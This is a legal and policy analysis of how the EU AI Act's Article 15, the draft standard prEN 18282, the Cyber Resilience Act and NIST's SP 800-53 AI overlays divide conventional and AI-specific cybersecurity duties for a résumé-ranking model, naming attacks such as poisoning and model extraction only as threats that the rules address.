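*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes the "system vulnerabilities" of the first sentence from the "AI specific vulnerabilities" of the third. It proposes a replacement test for telling them apart, under which a weakness isn't specific to AI if it would remain after something other than AI took the model's place. For example, a stolen password works just as well against a résumé database with no model attached.

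The result of the replacement test can depend on what replaces the model. An applicant can plant phrases to fool a trained classifier, but such phrases could also fool a simple program that counts keywords, so under a strict test they might count as a conventional problem. The test works better on the exact weakness, here a preference the model learned from data, than on the general kind of attack.

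Jugel (2025), in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation for the Commission's AI Office, says that the Cyber Resilience Act sets general cybersecurity rules for digital products and the AI Act sets AI-specific ones. If so, Article 15 of the AI Act would add little about conventional measures such as patches and passwords. But Jugel also lists compliance with state-of-the-art cybersecurity practice among the requirements for high-risk systems, and describes AI cybersecurity as "not just security of IT infrastructure". Both points suggest that Article 15 covers infrastructure too.

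*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* makes a related argument, that Article 15 matters less because other EU cybersecurity law already covers high-risk systems. But that law doesn't cover every provider. NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important organisations, applies by sector, and the paper lists sectors from energy and banking to health and space. A small company that sells hiring software may fall outside the directive. The paper also acknowledges that the Cyber Resilience Act regulates products and affects an organisation's internal security only indirectly.

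The recruitment checklist includes NIS2 compliance among its questions on Article 15. That is sensible for a company that NIS2 covers, but Article 15 doesn't mention the directive. A company could meet its NIS2 duties without testing its model, and a company outside NIS2 still has to meet Article 15.

The broad reading, that Article 15(5) covers conventional vulnerabilities as well as AI-specific ones, fits the text better. The provision's first sentence makes no exception for conventional vulnerabilities, and it would be odd if a provider could meet a duty of resilience while leaving the inference server open to anyone.

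The disagreement over organisational measures comes from a difference in wording between two paragraphs of Article 15. Article 15(4), on robustness against errors and faults, requires "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, mentions only "technical solutions". Nolte and colleagues treat the omission as a gap in the cybersecurity rules. Kamara and Bassini read Article 15 as requiring both kinds of measure to make a system resilient, and compare it to the EU's data protection law, which expressly requires both.

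Nolte and colleagues have the better argument on paragraph 5. Kamara and Bassini don't tie their reading to a particular paragraph, and the words they rely on appear in the paragraph on robustness. The difference may be small in practice, because Article 9 requires a risk management system and Article 17 a quality management system, so a provider has to organise its work and assign responsibilities anyway. A provider would also struggle to keep a server patched for years without making someone responsible for it.

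### The steps in prEN 18282

A working group of JTC 21, the European committee on AI, wrote the draft standard. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the free sample of the May 2026 draft, contains the table of contents, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. The full text of DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, costs at least €149.80.

The draft sets out an overall framework in clause 5 and then seven steps for the provider to follow. The examples below apply the clause titles to the résumé model and aren't from the standard.

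| Clause | Step | Possible work on the résumé model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the relevant circumstances | List the applicant records, model versions and places where outsiders can submit data |
| 7 | Identify AI-specific vulnerabilities | Note that the model learns from hiring outcomes that staff enter by hand |
| 8 | Identify threats | Consider who might want to falsify those outcomes |
| 9 | Determine the relevant risks | Estimate how likely this is and how many applicants it could harm |
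| 10 | Select and implement measures | Check new records before training and keep a clean earlier version |
| 11 | Verify and test | Add false records to a test copy and see whether the checks find them |
| 12 | Document the work | Record the risk, the measures and the test results |

CEN and CENELEC intend the results of these steps to feed into the provider's overall risk management rather than form a separate system. They are writing another standard for that overall process, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and submitted the draft for enquiry in the same month.

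Clause 10 closely follows the third sentence of Article 15(5), with a subclause for each of the Act's five threats, in the same order. Each subclause has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack. The résumé company, for example, might prevent data poisoning by limiting who can enter hiring outcomes, and detect it by watching for sudden changes in the records. It could respond by stopping the next round of training, and resolve the problem by restoring the records and retraining the model.

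The draft uses "control" more narrowly than usual, to mean a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. For example, the company might limit how far one month's records can change the rankings, so that an undetected attack does less damage.

A sixth subclause covers generative AI, including language models. It is about a page long and has no headings for the five kinds of measure, although the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. Article 15(5) doesn't name prompt injection, so the working group had to go beyond the Act's list to include it.

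The testing clause covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also has headings for the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-team tests (in which specialists play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. A test result means little unless the tester specifies what the attacker is assumed to know, because an attacker who has the model weights can usually design better hostile inputs than one who can only send queries.

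The draft standard's introduction makes allowance for methods that don't yet work well. If a provider can't reasonably use a technique, it may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection. CEN and CENELEC also state that nobody can eliminate every risk and that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks, which is realistic given how often researchers have broken published defences.

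### Where the draft separates AI from conventional security

According to its introduction, the draft standard "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects". Conventional requirements for the supporting infrastructure "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". A DIN project entry also describes the subject as cybersecurity for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity".

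The definition of conventional cybersecurity is just "non-AI-specific cybersecurity". It refers back to the definition of "cybersecurity for AI systems", which comes from Recital 76 and covers the activities needed to make an AI system resilient against malicious third parties. Together, the definitions make conventional cybersecurity part of what an AI system needs to be resilient, but they don't explain how to decide whether a particular activity is conventional.

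The draft's introduction describes its subject as matters that arise from the characteristics of AI systems, including models, training data and inference data. Clauses 7 and 8 each have a heading for the scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities or threats, and Annex D covers AI-specific assets. The working group made that annex normative, so it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The boundary therefore probably depends on both assets and weaknesses, and the two tests can give different results. When a thief copies model weights from storage, for example, the asset is specific to AI but the weakness is conventional.

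Other definitions in the draft include infrastructure. According to a note on cybersecurity risk, risks can arise when threats exploit vulnerabilities in the AI system "or its supporting infrastructure". The draft also defines an AI system's environment as the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors that influence its security, and describes this environment as the assets that need protection. A careful provider might identify an unpatched server as a risk under these definitions, then find that the measures for fixing it are outside the draft's scope. If the provider has a general security programme, it should pass the risk on to that programme.

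The definition of a confidentiality attack has the opposite problem. The main text covers any attack that compromises an AI system's confidentiality, such as extracting model parameters. A note adds that such attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". That describes extracting a model through queries, but not copying its weights from a disk. A lawyer could perhaps call the storage system an interface, but the examples in another note, such as model inversion and membership inference, involve learning something from the model's outputs.

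By contrast, the definition of data poisoning covers any manipulation of training data, however the attacker gains access, whether through a public form or a stolen password. It also covers data that a system retrieves while in use, which goes beyond the training data set named in the Act.

The cases below show where the duty in Article 15(5) and the draft's stated scope differ.

| Case | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
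|---|---|---|
| Someone alters training records with a stolen password | Covers it | Covers the poisoning, but leaves general account security to other rules |
| Someone copies the weights from storage | Disputed, because the thief alters nothing | Probably outside, because of the note on outputs and interfaces |
| Someone extracts the model through queries | Covers it as a confidentiality attack | Covers it by name |
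| A model file carries malicious code | Covers it if the code alters the system's use, outputs or performance | Unclear, because the file is a pre-trained component but the code is ordinary malware |
| Costly inputs overload the inference server | Covers it as an attack on performance | Unclear, because clause 10 has no heading for it |
| An attacker uses a flaw in a serving library to change rankings | Covers it | Outside, as conventional security |

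The draft doesn't make up for these omissions by requiring another standard. Clause 2 of prEN 18282 lists no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply to comply with a standard. Its definitions of attack, confidentiality and integrity come from the vocabulary of the ISO/IEC 27000 series, but a provider doesn't have to follow ISO/IEC 27001 or any other security management standard.

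The draft's advice on security management is in Annex B, which recommends setting up an AI management system, following good software engineering practice and including AI in the organisation's information security management. Annex C lists related standards. Both annexes are informative, so a provider can ignore them and still comply. This fits poorly with the draft's stated scope, which covers "organizational and technical solutions". The main clauses may still contain some organisational requirements, since the draft's definition of a control allows for them.

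### What a provider would still have to prove

If the Commission cites prEN 18282 with its current scope, the presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act would cover the AI-specific part of Article 15(5) but not the rest.

Suppose the résumé company follows the finished standard in full. It checks its records for poisoning, tests the model with hostile résumés and documents the results. If a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, doubts those measures, it has to show that they fall short. But if an intruder uses a known flaw in the inference server to move certain candidates to the top, the company has no presumption to rely on for that server. It would need other evidence that the system was resilient, such as patch records, access rules and reports from simulated attacks.

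Standards are voluntary, so a company without a presumption of conformity isn't necessarily breaking the law. If its server is well run, it could show that it complied, but it would have to decide for itself which evidence is enough, and an authority might disagree.

Providers of hiring software assess their own systems, then sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. The declaration covers all of Article 15, including the conventional cybersecurity requirements that the draft standard leaves out. A manager who signs it because the company has followed the standard may be declaring compliance with requirements the company hasn't checked.

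CEN and CENELEC intend providers to use the draft with other harmonised standards under the AI Act, but those standards won't fill much of the gap. Jugel lists ten subjects for them, only one of which is cybersecurity. The others include risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight. The risk and quality management standards can make a company look for problems and assign someone to fix them, but they are unlikely to specify how to secure a server. Under a separate rule, some products can meet Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

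The limits of the presumption will depend on Annex ZA, which maps the standard to the Act. If the annex maps the standard only to the AI-specific vulnerabilities in the third sentence of paragraph 5, the limit will be clear. If it lists paragraph 5 without qualification, a provider might claim a presumption for its servers as well, despite the wording of the standard's scope. The Commission should check the mapping before it cites the standard.

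### Whether the standard should leave conventional security out

The main argument for leaving conventional security out of the draft standard is that other standards already cover it. A company that runs a payroll system and a résumé model on the same servers doesn't need two sets of rules for patching them. If the rules differed, it might have to follow both or explain why it had followed only one. JTC 13, the cybersecurity committee, is also better placed than a group of AI specialists to write requirements for networks and accounts.

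A narrower standard is also quicker to write. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) attributed delays in the AI standards to a shortage of experts, and adding a full set of server and network requirements would have increased those experts' workload.

One weakness in the argument about duplication is that a provider can use existing standards to secure its servers, but following them doesn't give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Many of the new European standards also aren't ready. The European Commission announced the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act only in November 2026.

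Conventional requirements can also "remain applicable" only to a company that they already cover. Several cover a bank, but for a small company that sells hiring software as an online service, the main one may be Article 15 itself, which the standard is supposed to make workable. The small company is also less likely to have a security team that would notice what the standard omits.

The split between AI-specific and conventional controls is awkward in practice too, because an attacker can steal a password to poison training data. Testing only the data checks could miss how easily the attacker got in. ETSI's EN 304 223 puts both kinds of control in one list, though in less detail than a provider would need for each.

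Excluding detailed conventional requirements is reasonable, but leaving out any link to them is harder to defend. CEN and CENELEC could require providers to name the conventional security standard they have applied, record which parts of the system it covers and explain any gaps. This would add about a page to the document without duplicating anyone's work, and an assessor would see immediately if a provider had applied no conventional standard.

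### The draft after the enquiry

CEN sent the draft to its national members in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage when they can comment and vote. DIN's consultation closed on 15 July. The public catalogues show neither the result of the vote nor any comments on the exclusion. The British standards body BSI's page for the draft, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, shows zero comments, but experts may have objected by email or through their national committees.

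Objections may come too late to change the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up the AI standards. If an enquiry has a positive result, they can skip the usual formal vote and publish the text. They then deal with the comments in the next version, which JTC 21 starts preparing immediately after publication. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, the exclusion will probably remain in the published standard even if several countries asked for a change.

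ETUC reported that, before the public enquiry, the Commission would assess whether each requested standard was suitable for harmonisation. The exclusion is therefore less likely to surprise the Commission, although an early assessment doesn't commit it to citing the final text.

The timetable is tight. The Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on its list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date is 16 months later than originally planned, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Lawmakers changed the dates in a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), and gave the delay in preparing standards as one of the reasons.

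The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Lawmakers instead adopted fixed dates, so providers will have to comply whether or not the cybersecurity standard is ready.

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the draft cybersecurity standard, lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The quality management standard took about three months from publication to citation in the Official Journal. If the cybersecurity standard kept to its date and took as long, providers of hiring software would have the presumption of conformity from about April 2027, less than eight months before the rules apply to them. They don't need to wait for the standard before securing their servers, because it won't cover that work.

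## How compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act counts as compliance with the AI Act

The draft AI standard doesn't specify how the résumé company should prove that its servers, accounts and software are secure. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) may provide a way. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's cybersecurity requirements can also be deemed to meet those in Article 15 of the AI Act. Most services that run only in a web browser can't use this route, and providers that do use it must still address AI-specific threats.

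### Which AI systems the CRA covers

The CRA regulates products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that a company supplies commercially in the EU. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) lists mobile apps, printer drivers, smart fridges and industrial machinery as examples. The CRA covers a product only if its intended or foreseeable use involves a direct or indirect connection to a device or network, which is true of nearly all business software. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, who will often also be the provider under the AI Act.

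A product also includes its remote data processing, so the law can cover a cloud server. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the test has three parts: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or was responsible for doing so. Recital 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives the example of a mobile app that depends on its manufacturer's database.

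According to the Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, software counts as a product under the CRA only if users obtain it and run it on their own side. A browser extension meets this condition, but a purely hosted service, such as a web application that people open only in a browser, isn't a product unless it supports a product's functions. The same résumé model could therefore fall inside or outside the CRA depending on how the company delivers it.

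| How the employer uses the software | Does the CRA apply? | Is a hosted model part of the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the program and the model on its own servers | Yes | There is no hosted model |
| Installs a program that sends résumés to the provider's inference server | Yes | Probably, because the program can't rank anyone without it |
| Installs a program that relies on another company's hosted model | Yes, to the program | Probably not, if the other company developed the model independently |
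| Opens the service only in a web browser | No | No |

Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reached a different answer before the final guidance appeared. It concluded that recruiting software on a cloud platform was a product under the CRA because the software constantly communicated with company databases. But a network connection isn't enough to meet the definition, because the employer must also receive software to run. The later guidance is more convincing on this point, although it isn't binding and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

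A provider whose service runs only in a browser has to prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly. The NIS2 directive covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies, but complying with it doesn't count as complying with the AI Act. The CRA also excludes medical devices, most road vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own cybersecurity rules. A provider of AI for diagnosing patients therefore can't use Article 12 of the CRA if its software is a medical device.

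Training infrastructure is harder to classify. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal systems from remote data processing, including the pipelines that automatically build, test and release software. A cluster that the résumé company uses only to train its model is probably excluded for the same reason. Under Recital 11, the requirements for remote processing also don't extend to the security of a manufacturer's whole network. An attacker could therefore corrupt the model on infrastructure that isn't legally part of the product.

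### What Annex I requires

Annex I of the CRA contains its essential cybersecurity requirements. Part I, which concerns the product, starts with a general duty to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks, then lists thirteen specific requirements.

The manufacturer must supply the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with a way to receive security updates. The product must control access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and process only the data it needs. Its essential functions must remain available during and after an incident, and it should disrupt other devices and networks as little as possible. The manufacturer must limit the places where an attacker could get in and the damage an attack could do. The product must also record relevant activity and let users permanently delete their data and settings.

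Part II is about handling vulnerabilities after they come to light. The manufacturer must:

- keep a list of the product's software components, known as a software bill of materials
- fix vulnerabilities without delay
- test the product regularly
- publish information about flaws it has fixed
- have a policy for coordinating the disclosure of vulnerabilities
- give people an address for reporting them
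- distribute updates securely
- provide security updates promptly and free of charge, with limited exceptions for tailor-made products

These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

All of Part II applies to every product. The manufacturer uses a risk assessment to decide which of the specific requirements in Part I are relevant, and must justify leaving any out. Neither part mentions models, training data or hostile inputs, and most of the text would apply equally well to software that doesn't use machine learning.

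### The three conditions in Article 12(1)

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), reproduced in Prighter's *High-risk AI systems*, sets three conditions for deeming a high-risk AI system compliant with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. These are that (a) the product meets Part I of Annex I, (b) the manufacturer's processes meet Part II, and (c) the CRA's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

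Under point (c), a purely conventional security programme is not enough. Suppose the résumé company patches its servers, encrypts its records and controls access, but never checks whether false records could change the model. If its risk assessment left out poisoning, it might reasonably claim to meet points (a) and (b), though a good assessment would include it. The company would still fail point (c), because Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

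The rule is somewhat circular, because a product counts as meeting Article 15 only if its manufacturer has shown that it reaches the level of protection in Article 15. The benefits to the provider are mainly procedural. It can use one risk assessment and one body of evidence for both laws, and it has a detailed list of conventional requirements, which Article 15 lacks.

Under the recitals to both laws, a system should count as compliant "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements of Article 15. That wording suggests a company could use its CRA evidence for servers and accounts, then prove the AI-specific part separately. But Article 12 itself makes all three points conditions, so a company that covers only half of Article 15 may not be deemed compliant with any of it. Accepting partial coverage would be more sensible, but a cautious provider would make sure the declaration covers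 every requirement.

An EU declaration of conformity is usually a short signed statement that can't demonstrate much by itself, because the evidence is in the technical documentation. The résumé company should therefore name Article 15 in the declaration and link it to the relevant test results. EU law lets a company draw up a single declaration for several laws, which makes this easier.

Deemed compliance also sounds stronger than a presumption of conformity, which authorities can rebut. In practice the difference may be small, because an authority that doubts the company's poisoning tests can argue that the company never met point (c). If the authority is right, the company does not qualify for deemed compliance.

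### What the AI Act's new paragraph adds

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added the same rule to Article 42 as a new paragraph 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Under this paragraph, high-risk systems that fall within the CRA and fulfil the conditions of its Article 12(1) count as complying with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

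Adding this option to the AI Act changes almost nothing in substance, because providers already had it under the CRA, which lawmakers adopted in 2024. Recital 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the purpose is to make the connection between the laws more visible, and that their interplay "should not be affected". Providers can now find the option in the AI Act itself, next to an older rule that gives a presumption of compliance to systems with certain EU cybersecurity certificates.

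Article 12 doesn't change the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. The new paragraph doesn't say this explicitly, but it mentions only cybersecurity, so those requirements still apply. The résumé company still has to show under the AI Act that its rankings are accurate enough and that ordinary errors don't easily disrupt them.

### Who checks the product

Both laws have procedures for checking a product before sale. Under Article 12(2), the AI Act's procedure normally covers the CRA requirements too, so the provider doesn't have to go through both. For hiring software, this procedure is internal control, in which the provider checks its own system. Some other systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. It can assess both sets of requirements if the authority has also checked that it meets the CRA's conditions for notified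 bodies.

Article 12(3) makes an exception for products with greater security risks, which the CRA lists as "important" (such as password managers, routers and baby monitors) or "critical" (such as smart meter gateways). If the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess such a product itself, through internal control, but the CRA requires a stricter assessment, the CRA procedure applies to the CRA's cybersecurity requirements. Internal control still covers the AI Act's other requirements.

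A baby monitor that recognises emotions could fall under this exception, because emotion recognition is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Its manufacturer could still avoid an outside cybersecurity assessment by fully applying suitable harmonised standards. For the more sensitive important products, such as firewalls, the CRA requires outside assessment or certification even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

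Orrick explains that a product's main function determines its category. Having a login page doesn't make the résumé software an identity management system. It is probably an ordinary product, so the provider would assess its servers, model and claim to meet point (c) itself, and nobody outside the company would have to review its poisoning tests before the software went on sale.

### Whether Annex I can cover data poisoning

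Each of the five AI-specific threats in Article 15 of the AI Act has a rough counterpart in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, but a provider could meet the conventional requirement and remain exposed to the AI-specific threat.

| Threat in Article 15 | Closest requirements in Annex I | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Access control and data integrity | False records from someone with permission to submit them |
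| Model poisoning | A list of components and no known exploitable vulnerabilities | A backdoor that nobody has found in a pre-trained model |
| Inputs designed to cause errors | Fewer places for an attacker to get in | A harmful résumé sent through the normal upload page |
| Confidentiality attacks | Protection of stored and transmitted data | Answers that reveal something about the training records |
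| Model flaws | Regular tests and prompt fixes | A weakness that no patch can remove |

Data poisoning is the clearest example of the problem. If an intruder uses a stolen password to change hiring outcomes in the training data, the requirements on access and integrity are directly relevant. They help less when a recruiter with a valid account enters false outcomes. A software bill of materials wouldn't necessarily help either, because it lists code libraries and doesn't show where the training data came from.

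The general duty at the start of Part I is more useful because it depends on the risks, whatever their source. The CRA also defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that learns from unchecked records could therefore be vulnerable even if its code had no errors. On this reading, Annex I covers poisoning, but it doesn't tell the provider how to prevent it or set a test for whether the provider has done enough.

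If model weaknesses count as vulnerabilities, a strict ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep nearly all models off the market, because researchers can find misleading inputs for most of them. The definition of "exploitable" narrows the ban to weaknesses that an attacker can use under practical conditions. The résumé company could argue that a planted phrase does little harm if a recruiter reads every application. That argument would be much weaker if the model rejected people automatically.

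The CRA's rules on security updates are also hard to apply to machine-learning models. The CRA requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new functions where this is technically feasible. Retraining a poisoned model may change the ranking of applicants who had nothing to do with the attack, so the two may not be separable. Addleshaw Goddard reports that a security update can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, if it changes the product's purpose or creates risks the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. The résumé company should therefore include regular retraining in its original risk assessment.

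### How much Recital 77 can do

The lawmakers recognised that Annex I contains little about AI. Their answer, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 77*, is that the CRA risk assessment should consider attempts to alter an AI system's use, behaviour or performance, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant. Recital 51 of the CRA is much the same.

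In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. If only Recital 77 mentioned poisoning, a manufacturer could argue that it was free to leave poisoning out. A company could also consider poisoning without resisting it, for example by writing two paragraphs about it, calling the risk low and doing nothing more.

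The limits on recitals matter less here because the articles create the duties. The CRA requires a risk assessment and a level of security that matches the result, and point (c) requires the level of protection in Article 15. Recital 77 helps interpret those duties by showing which risks lawmakers had in mind.

A conventional list can therefore support a claim of resilience against poisoning only if the provider adds AI-specific evidence, such as the results of planting false records in a test copy of the model. The provider could reasonably produce that evidence for point (c) by following the testing clause of prEN 18282.

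### Separating robustness from cybersecurity

Deemed compliance covers cybersecurity but not robustness, and the same weakness can concern both. Suppose a model ranks an applicant's résumé first because of its unusual layout. The error is a matter of robustness if the layout was accidental, but it is an attack, and so a matter of cybersecurity, if the applicant chose the layout to manipulate the ranking. An engineer would probably use similar tests and the same retraining to correct it in either case.

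The résumé company's retraining loop raises the same issue. The AI Act's robustness rules address feedback loops, in which a system's biased results influence the data it later learns from. A recruiter who trusts the model too much could create such a loop by hiring only the candidates it ranks highest, while another could deliberately falsify outcomes. The two recruiters differ only in intent, since both would distort the next version of the model.

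The law can still distinguish accidents from attacks, because a rare error may be acceptable if it happens by chance but not if an attacker can produce it at will. A provider should therefore test against someone searching for weaknesses as well as against ordinary variation in résumés. But it can't neatly divide the evidence between cybersecurity and robustness. Even if the CRA settled the cybersecurity question, an authority could examine the same faulty ranking under the robustness rules, so Article 12 of the CRA reduces the provider's model testing very little.

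### Two sets of standards

Standards could make this combination easier to use. In standardisation request M/606, the Commission asks CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for 41 standards to support the CRA. Most cover particular products, but some are horizontal and cover topics such as risk management and vulnerability handling for any product. In a separate request, M/613, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, including prEN 18282.

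A company that followed both sets of standards might cover nearly everything. The CRA standards would support its claims about access and updates under points (a) and (b), and prEN 18282 would support the AI-specific part of point (c). But different groups are writing the two sets, and each could assume that the other has covered a shared problem. Theft of model weights from storage is a likely example. The AI standard probably leaves it out as a conventional attack, while a general CRA standard may protect the file like any other data, regardless of how much damage a thief could do with it.

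The standards could also conflict. If the two risk assessments used different definitions or scales, the résumé company might rate the same poisoning risk as high in one and moderate in the other. It would then have trouble using a single declaration to show compliance with both laws.

The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and the product laws listed in its Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys. The CRA isn't on that list, so the Commission can ask for joint work on it but doesn't have to. This is a strange omission, since the same amendment highlights deemed compliance under the CRA.

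Most standards under M/606 are for important and critical products, not ordinary software such as hiring tools. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), officials were preparing a second request for standards to fill gaps for products outside those categories. When the final CRA guidance appeared in July, the Commission had not yet cited any CRA standard in the Official Journal, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Companies therefore couldn't yet gain a presumption of conformity by following one.

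### Guidance and dates

The final CRA guidance doesn't settle how Article 12 works for AI systems. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), said that later guidance might address the AI Act, and the final version went no further. The final version's rules on hosted software and internal pipelines apply to software in general, but they still matter a great deal to AI providers.

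According to the June minutes, the CRA team was already working with the Commission's AI Office on more specific guidance, in the form of questions and answers about security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. National experts saw a draft in May, and the Commission was tentatively aiming to adopt it by the end of 2026. The guidance would be most useful if it explained what evidence satisfies point (c) and whether a declaration that covers only part of Article 15 counts as partial compliance.

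The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, apply from 2 December 2027, nine days before the CRA's main duties apply on 11 December. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents under the CRA since September 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin in August 2028, after the CRA's main duties have taken effect.

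The nine-day gap could still matter after it ends, because under the CRA guidance a software version reaches the market when the company first supplies it, and later downloads of the same version keep that date. A version of the résumé software first released on 5 December 2027 would fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules but not the CRA's main requirements, unless the company later modified it substantially. It isn't clear whether the company could choose to meet the CRA early and rely on Article 12 of that act. It would be safer to keep direct evidence of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, or to release the new version on 11 December.

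## How NIST adds AI controls to an assumed security baseline

The EU's draft AI standard leaves conventional security to other documents but doesn't require a provider to follow any of them. NIST's overlay project in the United States is more specific. NIST assumes that an organisation already has the moderate-impact baseline from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, and advises on what to change or add for AI. This spares organisations with the baseline a lot of repetition, but one without it could follow the AI advice carefully and still leave its servers open to conventional attacks.

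NIST started its AI control overlays project in August 2025, after comments at a workshop persuaded it to write practical guidance based on existing frameworks, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026. The slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list some of the earlier feedback, including that security chiefs were already very busy and that practitioners wanted NIST to identify what was new about AI and not "reinvent the wheel". The overlays are voluntary, and NIST says that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

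### From assumptions to controls

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) presented an early version of the method in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*. An organisation picks a use case, assesses the AI risks, selects and adjusts controls, and then compares them with the controls it already has. They assumed that the organisation had a security programme and some controls in place, but they didn't name a baseline.

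By January 2026, NIST had added the moderate baseline to its assumptions. That month NIST published an annotated outline of the first overlay, on predictive AI, which follows these steps:

1. Assume a working security programme, with policies, a process for managing risk and a way of checking controls.
2. Assume that the AI system belongs in the moderate-impact category, where a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm, and that the organisation has implemented the matching baseline.
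3. Match the attacks in the AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
4. Identify which of those controls the baseline already contains.
5. Tailor the controls to two use cases, predicting when equipment needs maintenance and screening job applicants.

NIST keeps a baseline control in the overlay if AI changes how an organisation should apply it, so the overlay includes both baseline controls and new ones.

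NIST can tailor a control by changing the requirement itself, by filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities, or by adding to the "discussion", the explanatory text that follows each requirement. The catalogue is suited to tailoring because its controls are "flexible and customizable", according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

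NIST worked out eleven controls in detail. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a base control. For example, SC-07 is boundary protection, and SC-07(10) adds a requirement to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Limit the access of models, services and pipelines |
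| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Include libraries, model designs and pipeline settings |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Check how a change affects the model's behaviour |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Cover machine-learning libraries, and scan after major model changes |
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Look for poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information |
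| SA-11(02), threat modelling | No | Track weaknesses in the model, data and tools |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Set measures that a model must meet before deployment |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Apply lessons from earlier predictive AI systems |
| SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring | No | Watch for uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
| SC-07(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Stop people from extracting data by using the application |
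| SI-03(08), detection of unauthorised commands | No | Check the data entering a model for system commands |

### Two controls from the baseline

NIST applies least privilege (AC-06) to training pipelines, inference services and the programs that monitor models. Each should have its own identity rather than a shared account, and should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

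At the résumé company, the inference server could then read the approved model but not change the training records, so an intruder who took over the server couldn't use its account to poison the data. NIST links this control to data poisoning and model poisoning, which are AI-specific attacks, but the control itself is an ordinary access rule. The AI guidance helps the company identify which accounts need it. NIST also expects the necessary permissions to change over the model's life, so a pipeline that needs applicants' records during training might lose access to them afterwards.

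CM-02 requires an agreed record of how a system should be set up, which staff can use to spot unauthorised changes or rebuild the system after a failure. An ordinary record might list the operating system and network settings. NIST notes that such a record could omit machine-learning libraries, model architectures and some computing environments, and asks organisations to consider including them, along with data pipelines and the model's configuration files.

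If someone replaced a pre-trained component of the résumé model with a poisoned copy, a good record would show that the component was no longer the approved version. But the control only detects changes and doesn't test what a model has learned, so it would miss poisoning already present in the approved version.

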